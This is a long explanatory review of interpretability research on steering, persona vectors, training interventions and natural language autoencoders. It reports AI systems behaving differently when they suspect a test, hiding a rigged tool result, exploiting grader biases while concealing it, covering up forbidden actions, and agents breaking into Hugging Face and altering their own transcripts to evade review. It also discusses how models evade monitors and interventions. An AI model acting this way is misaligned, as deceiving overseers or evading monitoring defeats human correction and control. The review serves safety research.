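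1. A language model answers questions under a prompt that asks for evil answers, and again under a prompt that asks for the opposite. A second model filters out answers that don't fit.
2. The researchers run Qwen on both sets and take the difference in means over the answer tokens as *v*.
3. They fine-tune Qwen on evil answers while adding α*v* at layer 20 to every token, with α = 2.
4. They remove the vector and test the model.

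A language model rated 200 answers from each trained model for evil on a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen averaged 91.7 when trained without the vector and 33.3 when trained with it. On milder training data, the vector lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3. On the more extreme data, a random vector of the same length and a vector for sycophancy both barely helped. The model had therefore not simply learned to be evil only when an unusual vector was present, because any vector would then have lowered the score substantially.

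We can see why adding the trait works in a model with just one number. Let *x* be the model's own reading along the trait direction, and suppose it predicts the training examples best when the total reading is *t*. With the vector in place, let the loss be

*L* = ½(*x* + α − *t*)²

Gradient descent then moves *x* in proportion to

−d*L*/d*x* = *t* − *x* − α

Suppose *x* starts at 0 and *t* is 1. Without the vector, training raises *x* to 1, so the model acquires the trait. With α = 1, the vector already supplies as much of the trait as the examples show, and *x* stays at 0. With α = 2, the vector supplies too much, so training lowers *x* to −1. When the developer then removes the vector, the model has less of the trait than it had at the start.

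Grant and colleagues' measurements fit the third case. They compared the direction in which training pushed the activations with the evil vector. The average cosine was positive (0.0122) without the vector, so training was strengthening the trait, but negative (−0.0214) with it. The model's reading along the evil direction was 5.7 higher than the original model's after ordinary training and 7.0 lower after preventative steering.

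A common explanation, that the vector accounts for the trait in the data and leaves the model less to learn, is incomplete. It implies that the model should predict the training examples better with the vector in place. The model did so at low strengths, and did best at α = 0.75, but at α = 2, the strength used in the main experiment, its predictions were worse than with no vector. Overshooting can also explain why the method removes a trait that a model already has. When the researchers kept training an already evil model on evil data, preventative steering lowered its score by 61 points compared with training without the vector.

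They then tested whether the push along the evil direction matters by changing it directly, with no vector present. Reversing the push for one epoch (one pass through the data) lowered the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5, while reversing the push along a random direction had no effect. But removing the push along the evil direction left the score at 89.6. Training can evidently make a model evil without any push along this direction, so the one-number model leaves out much of what happens.

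### What preventative steering costs

Grant and colleagues tested whether the method also blocked other learning, using a second version of the evil data in which every answer was in capital letters. A selective method would block the evil and still let the model learn to write in capitals. Without the vector, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals, but with it only 50.8% was. At higher strengths, the method blocked nearly all of the evil but also stopped the model from learning the capitals.

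Preventative steering did better on a more practical task. In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, with 20 phrasings of each. Such training can also make a model hallucinate more, because the model has little basis for distinguishing a new fact from an invented one. They compared adding the hallucination vector during training with subtracting it from the finished model, choosing strengths that returned hallucination to its level before fine-tuning.

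| Model | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| After fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, then steered while running | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 79% |

Steering the finished model also lowered its MMLU score substantially, while preventative steering did not, probably because the weights can adapt to a vector that is present during training. Preventative steering still lowered the model's score on the facts it was supposed to learn by 14 percentage points.

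In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues trained each of three models on data that showed either sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait to between 89% and 100%. The table gives results at their highest steering strength. The last two columns show how often the model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

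| Model | Trait in the data | Trait with steering | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
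| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. Most of this change was an improvement, and some of it probably reversed damage from the training data, since the models trained to hallucinate had become much more willing to help with harmful requests. But sycophancy steering made Llama slightly less safe, and scores on a second safety test sometimes moved in the opposite direction from HarmBench scores. MMLU scores and coherence hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects.

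The traits remained strong in most cases. This may be partly because Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them. Grant and colleagues also steered at one layer and found little effect on hallucination, which fell from 99.3 to 86.0. Each of Tang and colleagues' figures comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

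Other researchers have used steering in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. *VSPO* (2026) describes a method that uses steering vectors to vary the answers the model tries.

### Goodfire's intentional design programme

In February 2026, Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* set out a larger ambition for such methods. Goodfire sells a platform for what it calls intentional design, so the essay's claims are also about its own product.

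The essay compares ordinary training to open-loop control, such as a heater on a timer that runs for the same time however warm the room is. A thermostat would make the heater closed-loop by adjusting it to the room's temperature. Developers usually choose the data and objective, train the model, test it, and adjust their choices for the next run. Goodfire wants to measure what a model is about to learn from each example and change that before the weights update.

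The essay illustrates the measuring part with a text in which the model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. For each SAE feature, Goodfire calculates

score = average over tokens of *z*(*d·g*)

where *z* is the feature's strength, *d* is its vector and *g* is the gradient in the residual stream. The scores show that training on this text would affect features for pirate speech and for phrases that begin with "So", as well as features for arithmetic. A developer could then ask the model to stop talking like a pirate, and the system would keep the arithmetic and discard the rest.

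Goodfire writes that algorithms for making this selection exist but does not describe one. It says that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model learns to express them another way. A deletion experiment by Grant and colleagues, including two Goodfire researchers, is consistent with this. Goodfire also says that its current techniques shape only relatively simple behaviours and that designing arbitrary complex ones is a long-term goal.

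The company has published experiments on parts of the programme. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAE features can predict what a model will learn from Dolci, an open dataset of paired answers with one marked as better. They compared the features of the better and worse answers, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the pairs. The comparison accurately predicted which groups of features would strengthen or weaken overall (R² = 0.9), but it was less accurate for changes specific to certain kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). It also identified examples that taught the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the model became easier to misuse after training.

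Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes as a reward. The probes find factual claims in an answer from Gemma 3 12B, flag likely hallucinations, and score the model's attempts to correct or retract them. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn higher scores. Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards* reports 58% fewer hallucinations on 999 test prompts, but this figure combines several effects:

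| Source of the reduction | Share of all hallucinations removed |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer in the first place | 10% |
| Corrections early in an answer prevent later errors | 35% |
| Corrections fix individual errors | 12.5% |

Only the first row shows a change in what the model says on its own. The rest of the improvement depends on running the probes and inserting corrections each time the model answers, so most of the total gain lacks the main advantage of intervening during training. The cost saving is clearer, since about 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500, and a language model that checked claims by web search would have used up that budget in three to five steps.

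### Routing around the intervention

As long as the training data reward a behaviour, gradient descent will keep strengthening whatever produces it. If a developer blocks one mechanism, the model may develop another with enough training.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, show this most directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give bad financial advice, which also made it misaligned in 40% of its answers to unrelated questions. They then looked for SAE features at layer 20 that caused misalignment when they strengthened them in the original model, and reduced it when they weakened them in the misaligned one. They chose 20 features and fine-tuned the original model again with an added penalty:

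*L* = *L*_task + λ · average of Σₖ max(0, *z*ₖ − *z*ₖ⁰)²

Here *z*ₖ is the strength of feature *k* in the model during training, and *z*ₖ⁰ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model. For features that weaken as the model becomes misaligned, the two terms swap places. The penalty is zero unless training pushes a feature in the harmful direction.

This worked well for one epoch. It reduced emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six kinds of training data, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the intended task fell by about 4%. Penalising random features did not work. The reported trade-off was also better than with preventative steering.

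When the researchers trained for more epochs, the misalignment gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze the layers after the penalty, so it did not depend on those layers learning to produce it. Replacing the layer-20 activations with the original model's while the model wrote its answers removed the misalignment, which showed that the signal was already present at that layer. A new search there found other features that could steer misalignment, and penalising both sets of features kept it lower. These results are good evidence that the model had learned to produce misalignment through features other than the first 20.

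Bhalla and Loeffler's group saw a different kind of evasion when they tried to strengthen refusals. They steered the model with a refusal vector on the better answer in each pair, but the vector then had less effect on the trained model. They suggest that training pushed the model to counteract the steering. They got better results by steering on the worse answers, to account for the refusals that the data were teaching the model to avoid.

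A contributor to the forum discussion *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objects that optimising against any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. A model rewarded by a probe on its own activations can learn to change those activations and keep hallucinating. Prasad and colleagues avoid this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the model as it reads the trained model's text, so the trained model has to change its text to earn a higher reward. Goodfire reports that the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations after training, and proposes using different interpretability tools for training and testing.

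Even with a frozen copy, the reward may not measure the right thing. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used SAE features from a robot-control model as a reward. Selecting movements by this reward produced much higher rewards, but the robot did not succeed more often.

The data determine how strongly training pushes against an intervention. If a narrow lesson fits the examples as well as a broad one, a modest intervention may be enough, because the model has little left to learn once it has learned the narrow lesson. If the data reward the unwanted behaviour itself, the pressure continues throughout training. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish understanding and controlling a training process from applying optimisation pressure to suppress behaviours that a model has learned. Misalignment can return even in the easier case, as it did in *BLOCK-EM*, where a narrow lesson was available.

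An unwanted behaviour can also survive in contexts that the usual tests don't cover. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Misalignment* that common fixes can hide emergent misalignment in this way. They studied inoculation prompting, in which the developer asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompts and removes the request afterwards. Riché and colleagues found that models trained this way could become misaligned again under system prompts that resembled the original request, including "You are not a malicious, evil assistant."

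### Better data or a better loss

Even a lasting intervention has to be compared with changing the data or the loss. Orgad and colleagues observe that alignment still relies on fine-tuning and data curation rather than on interventions based on understanding the model. Goodfire acknowledges in a footnote that a developer could solve the pirate problem by generating arithmetic solutions without pirate speech.

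Stopping training early may be enough to prevent misalignment in some cases. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined seven training runs in which models learned to write insecure code and became misaligned. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared, though only 75% in one run. Early stopping needs no access to activations, but the developer has to test for the right kind of misalignment during training.

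*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that training with a single system prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings while the models still learned the narrow task. In Grant and colleagues' main test, inoculation prompts lowered the evil score to 31.6, about the same as preventative steering. But the prompts did almost nothing for a model that was already evil, whereas the steering vector helped a lot.

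Bhalla and Loeffler's group compared several of these methods in a realistic training run. Training on Dolci made Llama 3.1 8B use more bold text, emoji, tables and other formatting, and the researchers tried to prevent this. Two methods worked best overall. One left out the training tokens that a classifier linked to the formatting. The other changed the reward:

*r′* = *r* − λ*s*

Here *r* is the original reward, *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted trait, and λ sets the size of the correction. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, changing the reward was also the only method that fairly consistently improved refusals of harmful requests without causing more refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals.

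These results favour changing the data and the loss over steering, but interpretability tools still helped with those changes. The researchers used probes, SAE features and steering vectors to decide which tokens to remove and how to score answers, even where they didn't intervene on the activations. However, the methods often reduced other kinds of formatting along with the one they targeted. For four narrower behaviours, such as flattering users who ask about physics, even the best method produced a statistically reliable improvement in only one.

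There are still reasons to expect methods that act on activations to help. They are likely to fail in different cases from methods that act on data, so a developer could use one to cover gaps in the other. Activation methods may be most valuable for problems that better data can't easily fix, such as a model that behaves well in training but not in real use. Some changes may also be easier to express in the many concepts a model has already learned than in a prompt or a set of examples.

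However, adjusting activations by hand after so much training can seem naive when a developer could train for the desired behaviour directly. The argument about the model's own concepts also applies better to SAE features than to a difference in means, which starts from examples that somebody had to specify in words. Building interventions into a large training run also means changing its infrastructure, so the benefit has to justify the work.

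One way to test the case for intervening on a model's internals is to use traits that a prompt can't produce. Riché and colleagues tested hate speech that a model refuses to write, sycophancy in a base model that doesn't follow instructions reliably, and a cipher that the model doesn't know. In the cipher test, the training answers were in encoded French, and the model was meant to learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering worked in two of the three tests. The researchers' own method trains a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted trait, attaches them while the model learns the task, and then discards them. It did well in all three tests and doesn't need a direction for the trait.

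## How AI developers use these tools and what researchers claim for them

AI companies have begun to use steering and other interpretability tools on their commercial models, mainly to test them before release. Much of the published evidence comes from Anthropic. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, its 2025 report on that model's safety tests, was the company's first system card to describe tests that used mechanistic interpretability tools.

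### Hiding the test from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sonnet 4.5 had a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind. But the model was also much better than earlier ones at recognising tests. If it behaved well because it thought it was being tested, we can't tell from this result how it would behave with a real user.

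Anthropic's researchers looked at which features had grown stronger during training. According to Transformer's news article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, these included features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". Such features were active when the model read emails designed to draw it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them by steering, the model mentioned far less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases it misbehaved more. The measured rate of misalignment rose to roughly 8%.

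Nanda describes a simpler way to get a vector for this. The researchers took the activations on a prompt such as "you're in a test", subtracted those on a prompt such as "you are talking to a real user", and steered the model against the resulting vector. This is the difference-in-means method with a single pair of prompts.

The extra misbehaviour has at least three possible explanations. The model may have stopped suspecting a test and behaved as it would in ordinary use, which is what the researchers wanted. The steering may have disrupted the model enough to make it behave badly, a possibility researchers usually check by steering with random vectors of the same length. Or the suppressed features may affect more than the model's suspicion of a test. Suppressing a feature for AI safety could make the model worse at recognising dangerous actions, and suppressing one for suspicious content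 could make it more trusting in general.

Random vectors can't rule out this last explanation, because they don't carry those concepts. The worry is realistic because Tang and colleagues found that a hallucination vector changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. Researchers could check by steering on tasks where the unsteered model shows no sign of treating the task as a possible test. If misbehaviour rises there too, the vector does something besides making the model less likely to treat a task as a test.

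Other evidence doesn't depend on steering. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi points out that some tests gave the model no way to know it was being evaluated, because the same situation could easily arise in real use. Sonnet 4.5 also improved on those tests. Zvi concludes that test awareness is not the main reason for the better safety scores, though it had some effect in many places. The 8% is therefore better read as a sign that the original 0% was too low than as an estimate of how often the released model misbehaves.

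By the standards of the opening section, this result is good evidence that the model was steerable on average. That may be enough for a safety test, because a researcher checking whether a suite of tests hides a problem can tolerate some replies in which the steering fails, as long as the model's average behavior shifts and the text stays coherent. A developer who applied the same vector to every customer's conversation would need much stronger evidence.

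A more realistic test is a stronger alternative to steering than a prompt about testing, which would itself reveal the test. Anthropic's researchers later had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. On every rewritten evaluation, signs of test awareness in the activations of Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, were either the same as on the original or weaker, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

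Test awareness remained a problem in later models. In a passage of the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card quoted by Simon Willison, Anthropic declines to report full results for three families of extreme scenarios, involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said it recognised these scenarios as tests, and Anthropic expected that it recognised them even when it didn't say so. Anthropic included test awareness in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card reports that the model talks about being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour.

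### Natural language autoencoders

During its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a tool whose main purpose is to describe activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does roughly what an SAE does, but it uses ordinary text in place of a dictionary of features. It consists of two language models:

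- The verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of one token in its prompt and writes a short description *z*.
- The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation.

Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²

where *ĥ*(*z*) is the reconstructed activation. The researchers first train both models on summaries, written by another Claude model, of the text leading up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can turn back into the right activation. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always gives the average activation and 1 if it is always exact. It starts at 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and ends at 0.6 to 0.8.

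This objective does not require the description to be true. The two models could in principle develop a private code, but there is little sign of one, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. Invented details are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims were more often right when they described the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them in other ways. The first two cases in the table come from the audit, and the others are later experiments on the same model.

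| Behaviour | What the NLA suggested | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| An early version answered an English prompt in Russian | The model had decided that the user's first language was Russian | They changed "vodka" to "champagne" in the prompt and still got Russian, then found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers |
| The model reported 491 when a rigged tool returned 492 | It had already worked out 491 and relied on that | They traced the influence of SAE features and found one for "ends in 91" active before the tool ran |
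| The model gave an even number when asked for an odd one | It knew that the system prompt promised a reward for even numbers | They edited "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference |
| The model rhymed "grab it" with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme at the end of the first line | They edited "rabbit" to "mouse" and steered with the difference |

The Russian case is the most useful of these to a developer because it revealed a correctable fault in the training data. Finding the faulty examples strongly supports the explanation. Retraining without them would show whether they caused the behaviour.

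In the rigged calculator example, the model hid the tool's result, which might mean it was trying to deceive the user. The NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, not before. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model was registering the discrepancy rather than planning to mislead the user. The feature tracing supports their account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't test their conclusion about intent.

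In the last two cases, the researchers passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and used the difference as a steering vector:

*v* = *ĥ*(*z*_edited) − *ĥ*(*z*_original)

The researchers added the vector at a single token. For the rewards, the vector increased the share of odd numbers more than a random vector did, and the model still always answered with a number. The edit mentioned only penalties, so the vector can't have worked just by making particular numbers more likely. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

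For the poem, steering worked only about half the time. Some results were odd, such as one that described a hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, although it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most at another layer.

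### Measuring test awareness without asking

Anthropic also used NLAs to look for cases where a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning contained no suspicion of a test. However, the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

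Nobody can check such a description directly against what the model believes, so the researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript as showing awareness of a test if the description of any one token referred to a test. This measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

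The choice of 50 tokens matters, because even a rare error adds up. If the method wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by mistake:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049

The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, the model voiced that awareness in more transcripts than the measure flagged, probably because the measure samples only 50 tokens from a reply that runs to thousands. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often a model believes it is being tested.

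The researchers then steered the model towards and away from test awareness, using vectors that the audit had produced by comparing a prompt about testing with a matched control prompt. The NLA measure rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. This is limited support, because the activations may still have contained the added vector when the NLA described them, and the NLA may have detected only that vector. The realistic rewrites are a better check because they change only the prompt.

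The audit tested steering the model away from test awareness on nine alignment evaluations. On six, the NLA descriptions and the model's words showed almost no test awareness even before steering. On the other three, test awareness fell steadily on both measures as the steering grew stronger.

A separate experiment compared NLAs with a simpler method, searching the model's training data. The researchers had AI agents investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the supposed biases of the systems that grade its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about the biases from invented documents describing a fictional Oxford study. Agents with an NLA could work out the cause of the behavior without seeing any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. But when agents could search the part of the training data that contained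 the documents, they usually found them almost at once, and the NLA gave no further benefit.

### Tests, monitors and products

All the steering of frontier models described so far took place in experiments, where a steering vector only has to work for as long as the test lasts and nobody outside the company depends on the model's answers. There is less public evidence about monitoring or steering a released product.

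Monitoring requires a detector that works on real traffic, but doesn't require changing any activations. When the monitor finds something, it can raise an alarm or stop the model. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that the company runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This establishes that such monitors exist, but is little evidence of how much misbehaviour they catch. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers monitoring more generally, and describes many techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

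The compute NLAs require is one obstacle to using them. An NLA generates around 500 tokens to describe one activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it impractical to describe every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Linear probes take much less compute because they need only a dot product, but someone has to decide in advance what to look for. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Philipp Dubach also warns that developers who reward a model for harmless-looking descriptions would teach it to satisfy the monitor.

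In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that investigators relied mainly on the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of their reasoning. The agents had looked into ways of altering their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts evaluated contained successful, small-scale changes. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in the published reports. According to OpenAI, the monitoring of written reasoning it uses on released models would have caught the early activity, but was not running at the time. The case shows why someone might want to read activations, but not how well that would have worked.

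Golden Gate Claude is still the clearest public example of a steered product, though it was a brief demonstration and Anthropic wanted people to notice the effect. CAFT and preventative steering are another way to bring these methods into a product.

In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, removing the model's suspicion that it was being tested made its test results worse. A developer could try the reverse and steer a model to suspect a test all the time. The experiment doesn't show that this would improve behaviour in real use, so researchers would have to test that separately. They would also have to measure helpfulness in ordinary conversations, because a model that doubted whether its users were real might become less helpful to them.

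### From complete explanations to specific problems

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a change of direction on 1 December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and six other members of the team, describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with experiments on current models.

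Nanda says much of the reason was the team's experience with SAEs. For the first half of 2024, the team tried to improve how well SAEs reconstructed activations in an interpretable form, and Nanda doesn't think it learned much. The team then asked what SAEs were useful for. They were good for generating hypotheses when nobody knew why a model did something, but steering vectors and linear probes worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

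The team now uses proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on today's models that stand in for a longer-term goal. If the goal is to make future models believe that nobody is testing them, a proxy task might be to make a current model believe this. Researchers can still explore freely, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. Nanda considers the Sonnet 4.5 experiment a good example of useful work, and stresses that the attempt to fully understand models contributed nothing to it.

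Researchers in the pragmatic programme claim that models are readable and steerable on average for some problems, and that careful investigation can find the causes of particular behaviours, but they don't claim reliable control in general. Henry notes that the DeepMind team also wrote that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. In *Whatever the Odds* (2026), Henry quotes an earlier post in which Nanda is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Nanda doesn't expect any current line of research to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence.

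Orgad and colleagues proposed in May 2026 that researchers judge all interpretability work partly by the actions it makes possible. They define an action as a decision that serves a purpose outside interpretability and that someone would not have made without a finding about a model. They ask how precisely researchers have specified the action and how well they have tested it. They count Anthropic's use of internal activations in the Sonnet 4.5 audit among the precise and well-tested examples.

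The condition "would not have made otherwise" is hard to meet. Anthropic found its faulty Russian examples after reading NLA descriptions, but a simple search for examples whose prompt and answer were in different languages might have found them too. To show that an insight from a tool was necessary, researchers would have to give the same problem to a team without the tool. The experiment with the deceptive Haiku model comes close to this because it varied which tools the investigating agents had.

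Orgad and colleagues' criteria for actions that change a model's output are close to the requirements for reliable control. They want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, effects that carry over to new settings, and little damage to unrelated abilities. But they offer these as a standard for the field to meet, and accept that many lines of research haven't yet been shown to beat the alternatives. They claim that interpretability can identify causes and has already supported some useful interventions.

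Exploratory research can lead to practical uses later. The key-value view of MLP layers came with no specific action attached, but it later led to methods for editing facts. David Bau argued in 2025 that nobody can predict which techniques will turn out to be useful, and Orgad and colleagues agree that not every study needs an immediate application. But even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who thought they were not actionable enough.

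Anthropic describes a similar change in its update of 3 December 2026, though with a different emphasis. Lindsey writes that the team used to aim for a complete explanation of neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts, but now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are to monitor misalignment that models don't mention and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

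One reason developers use these tools is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have carried out unwanted cyberattacks on real people and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers increasingly need to explain what went wrong.

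Of these priorities, monitoring requires developers to read a model's internals, and investigation also requires them to find the causes of its behaviour. If an investigation leads to better training data, interpretability has helped the developer change the model without steering it. That is useful, but it does not show that developers can obtain a chosen behaviour by acting on the model's internals.

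### The critics' case

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI before models become overwhelmingly powerful. In May 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argued that mechanistic interpretability should receive fewer resources and that safety plans should assume it will fail.

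The essay's main argument is that large AI models are too complex for us to expect to explain them from their smallest parts. Meteorologists, similarly, don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, or about a billionth of the size. If an explanation that short captured what the model does, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that does the same thing.

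An explanation that short also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. A developer who relies on a simple account of how a model refuses harmful requests may be wrong about the requests that matter most. A slightly better summary wouldn't fix this, because much of the model's complexity exists to handle cases that don't follow simple rules.

The essay then gives examples of interpretability work that fell short. One method for highlighting the parts of an image that a network relies on gave almost the same results after researchers randomized some of the network's layers. A neuron in BERT, an early language model, seemed to respond to a clear pattern in one set of sentences, but the pattern disappeared in another. DeepMind researchers spent months analysing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and their explanation held up less well when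 the task's format changed slightly. SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

The usual reply is that partial understanding can still guide action. Orgad and colleagues argue that incomplete insights can rule out hypotheses and suggest solutions. To find out why Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, Anthropic's researchers needed only one correct idea about that behaviour, which they could test. The argument about compression is weak here because an explanation of a single fault doesn't have to summarise the whole model.

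But the reply doesn't help someone who wants a guarantee. To show that a model will never deceive its users, researchers would have to account for the unusual cases, which a partial explanation doesn't do. Nanda largely agrees with the critics here. The essay's judgement that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" is harder to defend after the Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 audits, which came out later. But those audits also partly support the critics, because the Sonnet 4.5 experiment could use a simple difference between two prompts and didn't need a detailed account of the model's circuits.

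The essay recommends representation engineering instead, which starts from high-level concepts. Its writers report using it to make models more honest, more resistant to attacks, and less knowledgeable about dangerous subjects. They propose that developers set safety objectives and then "engineer the model's compliance" with them by acting on representations. This is closer to a claim of reliable control than anything in the DeepMind or Anthropic announcements, but the essay gives no figures to support it.

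The essay's criticism of mechanistic explanations, that they work on average but fail in unusual cases, also applies to top-down methods. Tan and colleagues found steering vectors that pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of test questions. A top-down approach may need less understanding to get started, but a developer still has to find out where it fails.

### What the control claim adds

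Mechanistic interpretability researchers already used interventions to test their explanations, as in causal abstraction and Anthropic's harm-pressure study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say explicitly that they have the same aim when they change the rhyme in the poem. They want to show that the NLA's description is causally connected to what the model writes, not to outperform other steering methods. Success in half of the attempts is evidence of this connection, because "mouse" would otherwise be an unlikely ending. The intervention would be a poor way to make a model write about mice, and the obvious alternative would be to ask for a mouse in the prompt.

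An explanation meets Orgad and colleagues' test of mechanistic faithfulness if changing a component has the effect the explanation predicts and leaves other behaviour intact. In their example, a researcher who has found how a model compares items when it sorts a list should be able to make it swap two particular items. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability used tests like this long before anyone proposed judging the field by the actions it enables. The new part is the comparison with prompting and fine-tuning, which comes from engineering. A correct explanation can fail that comparison, because a researcher could understand the sorting algorithm perfectly and still find that prompting the model is the easiest way to change the order of a list.
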